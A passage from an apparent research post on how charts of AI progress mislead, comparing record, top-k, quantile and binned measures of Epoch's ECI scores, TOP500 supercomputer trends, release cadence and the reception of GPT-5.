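That threshold is more generous than it seems, because Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions. They did this to keep large tests from dominating the results. They treat a test of 400 questions as one of 20, so if the top scores are around 90%, a gap of almost six percentage points between first and fifth place still counts as high saturation. With all 400 questions, the same gap would be 2.7 standard errors, which most statisticians would consider a real difference. Their count shows that leading scores are often close together, but not that those models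 are equally good. The index can also be high when the top models are stuck at a low score, far below any ceiling.

When the leading models near a benchmark's ceiling, the best score to date levels off because they have little room left to gain. Other models keep filling in the scores below. A reader could conclude that these models are catching up, even if the leaders' abilities were improving as fast as before. The ECI combines easy and hard benchmarks, so a ceiling on one test is unlikely to explain why the spread of ECI scores narrowed.

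### Measures between the best and the typical model

A chart doesn't have to follow either the single best model or the middle of the pack. It can also follow the average of the best k models so far, or the score of the kth best. When a new model with score s enters the top k, these change by simple rules:

rise in the top-k average = (s − old kth-best score) / k

new kth-best score = the smaller of s and the old (k − 1)th-best score

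With k = 5, a new model that enters the top five raises their average by only a fifth of the difference between its score and the old fifth-best score. However good the new model is, the fifth-best score can't rise above the old fourth-best score. The table shows the effect in the months after o1, using every model released by each date.

| After the release of | Date | Best score | Average of best five | Fifth-best score |
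|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before o1 | 16 December 2024 | 136.6 | 134.9 | 132.7 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 136.9 | 134.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 142.7 | 138.0 | 135.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 21 January 2025 | 142.7 | 138.2 | 135.8 |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 142.7 | 139.3 | 136.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 142.7 | 140.5 | 136.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 142.7 | 140.7 | 137.6 |
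| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.1 | 139.7 |

For the same models over the same 15 weeks, the best score rises twice, by 6.0 and 2.0 points, and the fifth-best score rises seven times, never by more than 2.1 points. The best score looks like a breakthrough followed by a pause, while the fifth-best looks like steady progress.

The average of the top five scores and the fifth-best score are both more stable than the record. If an error makes the best model's score five points too high, the record is up to five points too high, the average of the top five is one point too high and the fifth-best score is unaffected. But the fifth-best score lags behind the record. It reached o1's level on 6 May 2025, 140 days after o1 came out, so it would have misled anyone using it in January 2025 to judge what the most capable available model could do.

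A high average among the best five models also doesn't necessarily mean that many companies have reached that level. After o1's release, OpenAI had three of the best five models, all from the same family. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had all five between them. One fix is to count only each company's best model, although this turns the measure into a comparison of companies.

Both measures also depend on how many models come out. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points and never improve. The best of 500 models would still be expected to beat the best of 50 by almost 5 points. The fifth best would gain about 6 points, because it would be in the top 1% of models rather than the top 10%.

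A high quantile avoids this by fixing the share of models above it instead of their number. The ECI score that one model in ten exceeded was about 118 in 2023, 133 in 2024, 150 in 2025 and 159 in 2026. It rose by about 40 points, which is less than the median rose and more than the record did.

To fit a curve to a high quantile, statisticians use a lopsided penalty, known as the pinball loss. Let r be a model's score minus the height of the curve at that point, and let τ be the share of models that should lie below the curve. The penalty is

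ρ(r) = τ × r if the model lies above the curve

ρ(r) = (1 − τ) × |r| if it lies below

Zhang and colleagues set τ at 0.98. A model one point above the curve then adds 0.98 to the penalty and a model one point below adds 0.02, so the first counts 49 times as much. The total penalty is smallest when about two models in a hundred lie above the curve. In practice they used a slightly smoothed version of the penalty, which is easier for a computer to minimize. An ordinary trend line penalizes misses equally in both directions, so the many weak models pull it down into the middle of the scatter.

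Zhang and colleagues plot scores against training compute rather than time, but their reasons for avoiding the maximum apply to both. The maximum rises with the number of models tested, and it can depend entirely on one unusual result. One adapted version of the small model Llama-3.2-1B scored 83% on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, and 48% on the hardest level of MATH. The next-best models built on the same base scored 36% and 8%. That one model would set the maximum but have little effect on a high quantile. Zhang and colleagues didn't establish why it scored so high, but they note that other developers usually reproduce a genuine advance, while an isolated high score may come from overfitting to the test or leaked answers.

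A quantile curve can also be tested against later models. If the curve is right, about 2% of the next group should beat it. Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to one period and checked them against the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of models below the curve was within about two percentage points of the expected share. On the hardest level of MATH, more new models than expected beat the earliest curve, because the limit was rising.

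These curves are smooth by construction too. Zhang and colleagues compared an S-curve with a set of flat levels, one for each range of computing power, which allows jumps. On new data, the average penalty was almost the same for the S-curve (0.00493) and the flat levels (0.00500). The S-curve was more accurate in the share of models it put below the line, with an average error of 2.2 percentage points against 2.8. These results support the S-curve as a predictor, but they are only weak evidence against jumps.

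Estimating a high quantile also takes a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues had thousands of models, while the ECI dataset has about 60 a year. Only about one of those should lie above a 98% line, so the line would depend on one or two models, much like the record. A 90% line, with about six models above it, is more stable but further from the frontier. A quantile also depends on which models are in the dataset, so adding a thousand weak ones would lower it but leave the record unchanged.

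Some analyses use both the frontier and the full scatter of models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast benchmark scores in two stages. They first estimated how general ability rises over time, using only frontier models because the average model is a poor guide to when a new capability will first appear, and including weak models would have biased the estimate. They then estimated how general ability translates into a benchmark score. They expected that relationship to be the same for strong and weak models, so they used all models to get more data.

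### Three lines for supercomputers

The TOP500, published twice a year since 1993, ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers by how many calculations they perform per second when solving a large set of equations. For decades, it has plotted several measures on one chart. According to KTH's *top500 list a brief introduction* (2019), the chart shows the performance of the fastest machine, the 500th and all 500 combined, and performance roughly follows a straight line.

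The line for first place rises in steps. Sim, Khan and Vazhkudai (2020) studied the lists from 1993 to 2018 in *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers* and found that each new leader was, on average, about twice as fast as the last. Tianhe-2A led six lists in a row. A doubling looks small on the chart because each division of the vertical axis is a tenfold increase. The leading score has doubled about 25 times since 1993, so one doubling is only about 4% of the line's total rise.

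The line for 500th place is a kth-best measure with a very large k, so no single machine can move it far and it shows changes in the trend well. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, found that the first, 500th and average machines all improved by a factor of about 1.91 a year until 2008. After that, the 500th machine improved by a factor of only 1.55 a year. Over 11 years, the earlier rate would make it about 1,000 times faster, and the later rate about 100 times faster. The average didn't show a similar slowdown until 2013, because a few huge machines at the top dominate it.

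The 2008 slowdown would have been hard to spot from first place alone. With a new leader every year or two, it takes several steps to tell a slower trend from an unusually long wait. But first place, unlike 500th, shows how large a problem the fastest computer can handle. According to Sim and colleagues, the median machine was almost 400 times slower than the leader in June 2013 and still more than 100 times slower in 2018.

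The lines moved very differently in June 2026. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) reports that a new Chinese machine, LineShine, took first place with 2.198 exaflops (billion billion calculations per second), 22% more than the previous leader, El Capitan. The speed of the 500th machine rose by less than 4% in six months, to 2.66 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) from the 2.57 reported in *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026).

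The combined performance of all 500 machines rose by 25%, from 14.99 to 18.73 exaflops. LineShine alone was equal to 59% of the increase, and the top ten machines made up more than half the total, so adding up many machines does little to smooth out a jump if one of them is large enough.

TOP500 (2026) reports that the pattern reversed in November, with no changes in the top ten and only 27 new machines on the list, the fewest ever, while the thresholds for lower ranks continued to rise. A chart of the lower ranks would therefore show some progress over those five months that a chart of the leader would not.

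The comparison with AI has limits. The TOP500 always has 500 places, so the number of entries can't change its measures, and its benchmark has no ceiling at 100%. The ECI scatter has no fixed size and no fixed rule for which models to include.

### Could a real jump be invisible?

If the scatter can hide steps of one or two points, it might also hide a large jump by a single laboratory. OpenAI's first reasoning models are a good test of this because they produced the two largest steps in the record score up to Claude Fable 5.

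If o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 had never come out, the best score at the end of 2024 would have been 7.5 points lower, at 135.2 instead of 142.7. The median for the year would have been 122.4 instead of 122.5. Anyone tracking the median would have seen almost no sign of the jump when it happened, but it was visible in a plot of individual models, where o1 stood 6.0 points above the next-highest dot.

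More data would not easily solve this problem for the average. If one release in twenty comes from a laboratory that has just gained seven points, the average rises by 0.35 points. Scores within a year have a standard deviation of about 6 points, so an analyst would need roughly 2,300 models from before the jump and as many from after it to distinguish that rise from chance by the usual standard. At 60 models a year, collecting them all would take almost 80 years.

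A large gain by a laboratory that trails the leader is even harder to spot. Meta's best model in April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 133.03. Its next model in the dataset, Muse Spark, came out a year later and scored 152.56. That gain of 19.5 points is almost three times the largest step on the ECI staircase up to Claude Fable 5. Yet Muse Spark set no record, because the best model at the time scored 158.55. Its score is less than half a point from the 2026 median, in one of the most crowded parts of the scatter.

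Much of Meta's gain came from the long wait between its models. The record rose by 13.9 points over the same year, so Meta narrowed its gap to the record by 5.6 points. That is still a substantial change for one company, but neither the plot of the best score to date nor the scatter of all models shows it. It appears only if the chart joins each company's models with a separate line. Meta's line would run close to the bottom of the 2025 scores and then climb to the middle of the 2026 scores.

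## How monthly, quarterly and yearly bins change the picture

The charts so far plot each model at its release date. Many published charts instead plot one number for each month, quarter or year. Wider bins can make a record with flat stretches and jumps look like an almost straight line. The shape also depends on which number represents each bin and on the date the bin ends.

### Three numbers for one quarter

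A chart of AI scores by quarter could be based on any of three series. The first is the record at the end of the quarter, which is the best score of any model released up to then. The second is the best score among that quarter's own releases. The third is the mean or median score of that quarter's releases. If Eₖ is the record at the end of bin k and Bₖ is the best release in that bin, then

Eₖ = max(Eₖ₋₁, Bₖ)

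Unlike the record, the best score among a bin's new releases can fall from one bin to the next. The two differ only in bins without a new record. The table shows all three series, calculated from Epoch AI's September 2026 dataset.

| Quarter | Models | Record at end of quarter | Best release in quarter | Median release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 6 | 126.2 | 126.2 | 103.4 |
| 2023 Q2 | 17 | 126.2 | 121.9 | 94.3 |
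| 2023 Q3 | 16 | 126.2 | 121.1 | 109.0 |
| 2023 Q4 | 11 | 126.2 | 118.3 | 107.4 |
| 2024 Q1 | 13 | 126.5 | 126.5 | 111.6 |
| 2024 Q2 | 18 | 130.0 | 130.0 | 122.0 |
| 2024 Q3 | 19 | 136.6 | 136.6 | 125.7 |
| 2024 Q4 | 12 | 142.7 | 142.7 | 130.1 |
| 2025 Q1 | 12 | 144.6 | 144.6 | 136.6 |
| 2025 Q2 | 21 | 147.5 | 147.5 | 140.8 |
| 2025 Q3 | 16 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 144.1 |
| 2025 Q4 | 11 | 155.1 | 155.1 | 150.0 |
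| 2026 Q1 | 17 | 158.6 | 158.6 | 149.3 |
| 2026 Q2 | 24 | 162.5 | 162.5 | 150.7 |
| 2026 Q3, to 13 August | 17 | 162.5 | 161.6 | 155.2 |

In the summer of 2026, the record stayed the same, the best release scored 0.9 points below the previous quarter's best, and the median rose by 4.5 points. A journalist could have used the same 17 models to report no progress, a decline or rapid progress, depending on the series they chose.

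The opposite happened in the first quarter of 2026, when the record rose by 3.5 points and the median fell by 0.6. The median fell at least partly because the mix of developers changed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made 9 of the 17 models that quarter, a smaller share than their 8 of 11 in the previous quarter.

The best score among each quarter's new releases fell for three quarters in a row after GPT-4, from 126.2 to 118.3, because competitors were still behind GPT-4 and OpenAI's later releases scored lower. The decline also looks larger because the dataset gives GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023) a release date of 25 January 2024. With a November date, its score of 125.98 would have raised the best score for the last quarter of 2023 by almost eight points. The record would not have changed, because GPT-4 had already scored slightly higher.

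With monthly bins, the score of the best release falls much more often. From January 2024 to August 2026, it was lower than the month before in 12 of 31 comparisons. With yearly bins, it never fell, because every year had a new record.

The median can also change because of what people choose to test. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) studied 133 entries on the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. By 18 September 2025, the best entry had solved 76.8% of the tasks and the median entry 46.6%. Several weak results came in August, mostly from people running one simple agent, mini-SWE-agent, with different language models. A batch like this can lower a month's median even if no system has become worse.

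### The ECI record by month, quarter and year

The next table shows how much the ECI record rose in each month.

| Year | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 6.6 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 2026 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | | | | |

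The record rose in 17 of the 32 months. It never rose more than once in a month, so the monthly chart shows every step at its full size and omits only the exact day of each.

Quarterly bins remove the flat stretches. There were never more than two flat months in a row, so each of the ten full quarters from January 2024 to June 2026 had at least one record. The bins also combine small steps. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each raised the record by just over a point in the spring of 2024, and the quarterly bins show these as one rise of 3.5 points.

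How many bins are empty depends mainly on how wide they are compared with the mean wait between records. If records came at random times with a mean wait of m days, the chance of no record in a bin of w days would be

chance of an empty bin = e^(−w/m)

Since January 2024 the mean wait between records has been about 56 days, so the expected share of periods without a new record is 58% for months, 20% for quarters and less than 1% for years. In fact, 47% of months had no record and every full quarter had at least one, so the records were a little more evenly spaced than the formula assumes. A quarterly chart that began in 2023, however, would start with three quarters without a record.

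Wider bins also make the gains more equal. The last column below shows the standard deviation of the gains divided by their average. The monthly and quarterly rows cover January 2024 to June 2026, and the yearly row covers 2024 and 2025.

| Bin | Number of bins | Bins with a record | Average gain | Largest gain | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 30 | 17 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 140% |
| Quarter | 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 50% |
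| Year | 2 | 2 | 14.4 | 16.5 | 14% |

The yearly chart can look smooth or stepped, depending on how it is drawn. A line joining the year-end records of 126.2, 142.7 and 155.1 is nearly straight, and each record is within 1.4 points of the best-fitting line. Drawn as bars, the same values show two large steps of 16.5 and 12.4 points. The first is two and a half times the size of o1-mini's step, which is the largest by any single model in the dataset.

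Both drawings are correct at the end of each year but can mislead about the months in between. The joined line passes through 137.2 at the end of August 2024, when the record was 130.0. The bars make a rise of 16.5 points look sudden, but it came from six models over ten months.

An unfinished bin can make progress look slower than it is. The record rose by 7.4 points between the end of 2025 and 13 August 2026, so a bar for 2026 would have looked much shorter at that point than the two before it. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November raised the gain to about 19 points, although that score comes from a later version of the index.

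### Where the year ends

A yearly bin on a progress chart can end in any month. The table shows the yearly gains in the ECI record for several end dates.

| Year ends on | Gain in year ending 2024 | Gain in year ending 2025 | Gain in year ending 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 0.3 | 18.1 | 13.9 |
| 30 June | 3.8 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| 31 August | 3.8 | 20.0 | incomplete |
| 30 September | 10.5 | 13.4 | incomplete |
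| 30 November | 10.5 | 16.4 | incomplete |
| 31 December | 16.5 | 12.4 | incomplete |

When the same records are grouped by calendar year, progress appears to have slowed in 2025. If each year ends in November instead, progress appears to have sped up by more than half, and if each year ends in August, the second year's gain is five times the first year's. A difference between two yearly gains is therefore weak evidence that the pace of progress changed.

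December is especially important because OpenAI set records in that month in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's o1 came out on 17 December 2024 and accounted for 37% of that year's gain. If OpenAI had released it 15 days later, on 1 January, the gains would have been 10.5 points in 2024 and 18.4 in 2025.

OpenAI announced another model, o3, close to the same boundary, on 20 December 2024. Only safety testers could use it then, and OpenAI released it on 16 April 2025. Epoch uses the April date. If a chart used the announcement date and the same score, the gains would be 20.9 points in 2024 and 8.0 in 2025. The 2025 gain could be 8, 12 or 18 points, depending on how the chart dates two OpenAI models.

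The shape of a quarterly chart also depends on the month in which the quarters start. In calendar quarters, the first half of 2026 looks steady, with gains of 3.5 and 3.9 points. If the quarters start a month later, the gains are 6.6 points from February to April and 0.8 from May to July, which looks like a burst followed by a stall.

The claim that every quarter since early 2024 had a record also depended on a single date. The only record in the first quarter of 2025 was Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which Epoch's September dataset dates to 31 March, the last day of the quarter. The claim probably holds, because other sources give 25 March.

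### A single step in the AI Index

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses yearly bins in many of its charts. For its main comparison of AI with people, the *AI Index Report 2026* takes the best model of each year and divides its score by a human baseline. Each year's figure counts only models released that year, so in principle it could be lower than the previous year's.

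Some of the report's other yearly charts have only two points. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from near zero in 2024 to 31.3% in 2025. A line between two points is always straight, so the chart can't show whether the rise was sudden or gradual. The 2025 value came from GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released on 11 December.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) has a more dramatic example from SWE-bench, a test in which an AI system gets a real software project and a description of a fault, and must write a repair that passes the project's tests. AI systems could solve 4.4% of the problems in 2023, and this "jumped to 71.7% in 2024". On a yearly chart, the rise is one step of 67 percentage points.

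Dated results are available for much of the period. SWE-bench's news page and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* have results for the first eight months of 2024. Entry names in the 2025 AI Index include dates from December 2024, and LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified*, a page that tracks published scores, has the latest results.

| Date | Score | Tasks | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4.4% | not specified | best system |
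| March 2024 | 12.5% | full set | SWE-agent |
| 5 August 2024 | 20% | full set | best agent |
| 2 December 2024 | 55.0% | Verified | Amazon Q Developer Agent |
| 8 December 2024 | 57.0% | Verified | Gru |
| 20 December 2024 | 71.7% | Verified | o3, announced only |
| 29 September 2025 | 77.2% | Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 24 November 2025 | 80.9% | Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| By May 2026 | 93.9% | Verified | Claude Mythos Preview |

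The rise during 2024 was very large but came in more than one step. Other systems had reached at least 57% before OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score by at most 14.7 points. The o3 increase may have been smaller, because five entries with scores from 58.2% to 64.6% have no date in their names, and some may predate o3.

The table also combines different tests. The full set has 2,294 tasks, and the smaller Lite and Verified sets have 300 and 500. On 5 August 2024, the best agents solved 20% of the full set but 43% of Lite, so the choice of tasks alone could more than double a score. Verified came out eight days later, after people had removed tasks that seemed too hard or impossible to solve. *SWE-Bench Verified ⊊ real-world SWE tasks* (2024) says Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a new record on Verified on 30 October, well before o3.

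Martinez and Franch explain that the Verified leaderboard also includes older systems under their original dates, so the 4.4% from 2023 might be a Verified score added later. If so, the AI Index compared the same tasks in both years. If the 4.4% came from the full set, part of the 67-point rise came from switching to easier tasks.

The year of the 71.7% score is also uncertain. The highlights of the 2025 edition place it in 2024, but the main text gives "early 2025". The 2026 edition puts the best 2024 result on Verified at about 60% of the human baseline. A baseline can't exceed 100%, so a score of 71.7% would be at least 71.7% of it. The 2026 edition must therefore have used a lower score for 2024, which would make sense if it moved o3's score to 2025.

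The apparent pace depends heavily on whether o3 counts for 2024 or 2025. If it counts for 2024, the best score rose by 9.2 points in 2025, from 71.7% to 80.9%. Counting it for 2025 instead lowers the starting point to between 57.2% and 64.6%, which makes the rise 16 to 24 points.

Even the 9.2 points are uncertain, because a score depends on both the model and the software around it. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, notes that developers use different setups when they report SWE-bench scores. LLM Stats lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9%, but the 2026 AI Index gives it 76.8% in a comparison that ran every model with the same agent. The gap of about four points is almost half the supposed gain for 2025. Small changes to the set of tasks matter much less. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks, which would change GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

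Claude Mythos Preview's 93.9% was still the top score on Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* list in June 2026, so the next step can be at most 6.1 percentage points, however much better the next model is. Vals AI has archived its version of the test.

### Finer sampling and true jumps

Wide bins can merge many small steps into a large one, so it helps to check whether a large gain persists in narrower bins. If the score climbs continuously, the gain in each bin shrinks with the bin's width, but a bin that contains a jump still has a large gain, however narrow it is. The table compares a steady climb of 12 points a year, a single jump of 6 points on an otherwise flat line, and the ECI record.

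| Bin | Steady climb, gain per bin | Single jump, largest gain | ECI record, largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 12 | 6 | 16.5 |
| Quarter | 3 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Month | 1 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Day | 0.03 | 6 | 6.6 |

The largest ECI gain is smaller with quarterly bins than with yearly bins, because the yearly gain combined several records. It is 6.6 points with both quarterly and monthly bins, the size of o1-mini's step.

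Aït-Sahalia and Jacod (2009), in *Testing for jumps in a discretely observed process*, turned this principle into a statistical test for financial prices. The test measures how much a price changes in each short interval, raises the size of each change to the fourth power and adds up the results. It then does the same with intervals twice as long and compares the totals:

S = total for long intervals / total for short intervals

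As the intervals become very short, S approaches 1 if the price jumped and 2 if it moved continuously.

The two values follow from how random price movements grow over time. In an interval twice as long, a typical continuous movement is larger by a factor of √2. Its fourth power is four times as large, but there are only half as many intervals, so the total doubles. A jump contributes the same amount whether the interval around it is long or short. The fourth power also gives a large jump far more weight than many small movements, so if there are any jumps, the total depends almost entirely on them.

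For the ECI record, S is exactly 1 with intervals of one and two days. Records are at least 16 days apart, so each step falls in its own interval and contributes the same amount to both totals. By this test, the record would therefore count as jumping. But a laboratory that improves steadily and releases a model every month would get the same result, because its best public score also rises in steps.

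The test detects jumps in the public record, but it doesn't show whether a laboratory's ability also jumped. Daily values of the record don't help, because they only repeat the last score until the next release.

The record also violates the test's assumptions. Aït-Sahalia and Jacod assume that some continuous random movement is always present, as in share prices, but the record is flat between releases. Their results also require a very large number of observations. They applied the test to every 2005 trade in the Dow Jones stocks, while the ECI record from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 has 18 values. They point out that, without assumptions about the process, the same observations could come from a continuous line that joins them or from a path that stays flat and then jumps. The same applies to the yearly ECI values, which can be joined with a line or drawn as steps.

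A laboratory could come closer to a valid test by scoring its unreleased models every day, which would give it measurements from periods when the public record is flat. But the test also assumes exact observations, and random errors in the daily scores could look like real movements or even jumps.

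## How often a laboratory releases models

Between releases, only the laboratory knows how much its models have improved. If they improve at a steady rate, the size of the public steps and how far the best public score falls behind the laboratory's internal progress depend only on how often it releases models.

### Steps and shortfalls at a constant rate

The earlier example of a laboratory that gained 12 points a year and released a model every six months had six-point steps and an average shortfall of three points. In general, if a laboratory improves by r points a year and releases its best model every T years, then

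step = r × T

The shortfall grows from zero to a full step between releases, so

average shortfall = r × T / 2

The table uses a rate of 14 points a year, which is Epoch's trend since September 2024. Seven weeks is about the median time that a model has held the top ECI score since GPT-4.

| Time between releases | Step | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 14 | 7 |
| Six months | 7 | 3.5 |
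| Three months | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Seven weeks | 1.9 | 0.9 |

A laboratory that switches from yearly releases to one every seven weeks reduces its average shortfall from 7 points to 0.9. In the first full year after the switch, its average public score would be about 20 points higher than in the year before, with 14 points from the usual yearly progress and about 6 from the more frequent releases. That looks like a 43% acceleration, but the laboratory's research is no faster, and a year later the average would again be rising by 14 points a year.

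Similarly, if the laboratory holds back each finished model for d years, the shortfall grows by r × d, and shortening the delay gives another one-time gain. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, from the newsletter Obsolete, describes such a change after GPT-4. OpenAI had built ChatGPT on technology that was nearly a year old, but once it had serious competitors, companies began to release models almost as soon as they had trained them. At 14 points a year, shortening the delay by six months would raise the public record by 7 points.

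### How release schedules changed from 2023 to 2026

The next table shows the number of days on which each of the three leading companies released at least one of the models in Epoch AI's September 2026 dataset. The average number of days per release date is in brackets.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 (122) | 3 (122) | 2 (183) |
| 2024 | 8 (46) | 4 (92) | 6 (61) |
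| 2025 | 10 (37) | 6 (61) | 12 (30) |
| 2026, to 13 August | 6 (38) | 7 (32) | 6 (38) |

All three companies released models far more often in 2026 than in 2023. Most of OpenAI's increase came in 2024, and its pace was about the same in 2026 as in 2025. Google's pace slowed slightly in 2026, while Anthropic's kept rising. The dataset leaves out some models and includes minor updates, so the trend is more reliable than the exact counts.

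A count of major models gives a similar result. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) (the title begins "A new flagship every six days on average") describes a chart widely shared in September 2026. On that chart, OpenAI and Anthropic together released one major model every 73 days in 2023 and one every 18 days in 2026. Because these figures combine two companies, each company's average gap between releases is longer. From January to 22 September 2026, Anthropic released eight flagship models, one every 33 days, and OpenAI released six, one every 44 days.

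A company can release models more often by adding product lines, without replacing its best model any faster. 新智元 reports that Anthropic's average wait between models fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second. But the Opus line did not speed up over the summer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, at intervals of 57 and 60 days. It also released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 that summer.

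How often a company beats its own best score is a better measure for the staircase. Anthropic's history on the ECI clearly shows the effect of cadence.

| Period | Times it beat its own best | Mean wait (days) | Mean step | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2024 to February 2025) | 3 | 120 | 5.1 | 15.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2025 to February 2026) | 5 | 69 | 2.6 | 13.9 |
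| Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5 (February to June 2026) | 3 | 41 | 2.5 | 22.1 |

Anthropic's rate of improvement was similar in the first two periods, but its average step was half as large in the second because it released better models more often. Anyone who judged its progress by the size of each step would have wrongly concluded that it had slowed sharply.

In the third period, the steps stayed about the same size but came much faster. The rate of 22 points a year is not very reliable, because it covers only four months and depends heavily on Claude Fable 5, which came out 12 days after Claude Opus 4.8 and beat it by 4.8 points. Without Claude Fable 5, the rate would be 9 points a year. But the combination of steady steps and shorter waits is what one would expect if a company releases a model whenever it has gained a certain number of points, s, instead of on fixed dates. Then

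wait = s / r

If research becomes twice as fast, the time between releases halves and the score gain per release stays the same. Frequent releases can therefore result from faster progress, but they can also make progress look faster than it is. 新智元 favors faster progress as the explanation and cites Anthropic's own figures, in which the share of AI research work that Claude could lead independently rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The number of releases can't show which explanation is right, but the number of points gained per year can help.

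Companies can also slow their releases for reasons unrelated to research. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (19 August 2026), Siegler described the frontier as "sort of paused". There was no formal agreement to slow down, but the White House was planning to vet leading models before their wide release, and other AI leaders had endorsed a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a body to test such models. If a pause delays releases while research continues, the next step in the best score will be larger.

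OpenAI's next major model fits that pattern. OpenAI's best score was GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.71, from 23 April, until it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 133 days later. At 14 points a year, the best score should rise by 5.1 points in that time. GPT-6 Astra scored 169, about 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, so the wait could account for around 70% of the rise. Faster progress, chance or the change of index version between the two scores may explain the rest.

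### GPT-5's two sizes

GPT-5 is the best-known example of a model whose apparent improvement depends on what was released before it. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. The table shows its lead over several earlier OpenAI models on the ECI.

| Compared with | Months earlier | ECI | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29 | 126.19 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 128.80 | 21.2 |
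| o1 | 8 | 142.67 | 7.3 |
| o3 | 4 | 147.06 | 2.9 |
| o3-pro | 2 | 147.51 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 raised the record by only 2.5 points, because o3-pro already held it. Nine other models had set records since GPT-4, and four of them (o1-mini, o1, o3 and o3-pro) contributed 15.6 of the 23.8 points gained between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If OpenAI had released nothing between those two models, its own best score would have risen by 23.8 points in one day. The overall record would still have risen by only 3.1 points, because xAI had released Grok 4, which scored 146.91, a month earlier.

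GPT-5's step was smaller than GPT-4's, but it also followed a shorter wait, so it is not evidence that progress had slowed. In an earlier analysis that included models from before 2023, Epoch AI scored GPT-3.5 at 118.6 and GPT-4 at 125.8. That step of 7.2 points was almost three times GPT-5's, but it came after 364 days instead of 58. Per year, GPT-4's step comes to about 7 points and GPT-5's to about 16. A single step is a poor estimate of a rate, and GPT-3.5's score is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 104 to 122.

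Epoch AI compared whole generations instead. On METR's time horizon, GPT-4 was a 36-fold improvement on GPT-3 and came out 34 months later, which works out to one doubling every 6.6 months. GPT-5 was a 25-fold improvement on GPT-4 and came out 29 months later, or one doubling every 6.2 months. The pace was therefore almost the same, and Epoch likewise concludes that both gains fit the longer-term trend.

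The multiples also depend on the tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a larger and revised set of tasks lowered GPT-4's time horizon from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and raised GPT-5's from 138 to 214 minutes. On these tasks, GPT-5's time horizon is 61 times GPT-4's, a doubling every 4.9 months. METR did not retest GPT-3, because that would have required major changes to the software that lets the model use tools, so there is no revised figure for the 36-fold gain.

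Epoch's comparison of ordinary benchmarks has further limits. Most tests on which GPT-3 earned a meaningful score were too easy by the time GPT-5 came out, so Epoch used different tests for each generation. It chose tests that were widely cited at the time and that the earlier model had struggled with, which makes large gains likely in both cases. Epoch calls the approach naive and the choice of benchmarks subjective. For three tests, it had no scores for the original GPT-4 and used later versions of the model, so the true gains to GPT-5 were probably larger than reported.

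### Why GPT-5 seemed a small advance

Many people judged GPT-5 a disappointment, and some of their evidence was sound. The forecaster Wildeford pointed out in *GPT-5* that the model scored in the same range as Google's and xAI's models on GPQA and did not beat Grok 4 on ARC-AGI. Its progress on FrontierMath only matched the trend. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) lists the many models OpenAI had released since GPT-4 and describes an industry-wide shift from giant leaps to incremental gains.

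GPT-5 was a small upgrade for someone already using o3-pro, but someone who had used only GPT-4o could have gained up to 21 points. GPT-5's score comes from a setting that makes it think for a long time, so its quick answers were probably less impressive. The best available model had improved only a little in two months, but that doesn't mean progress over the previous two years had been slow.

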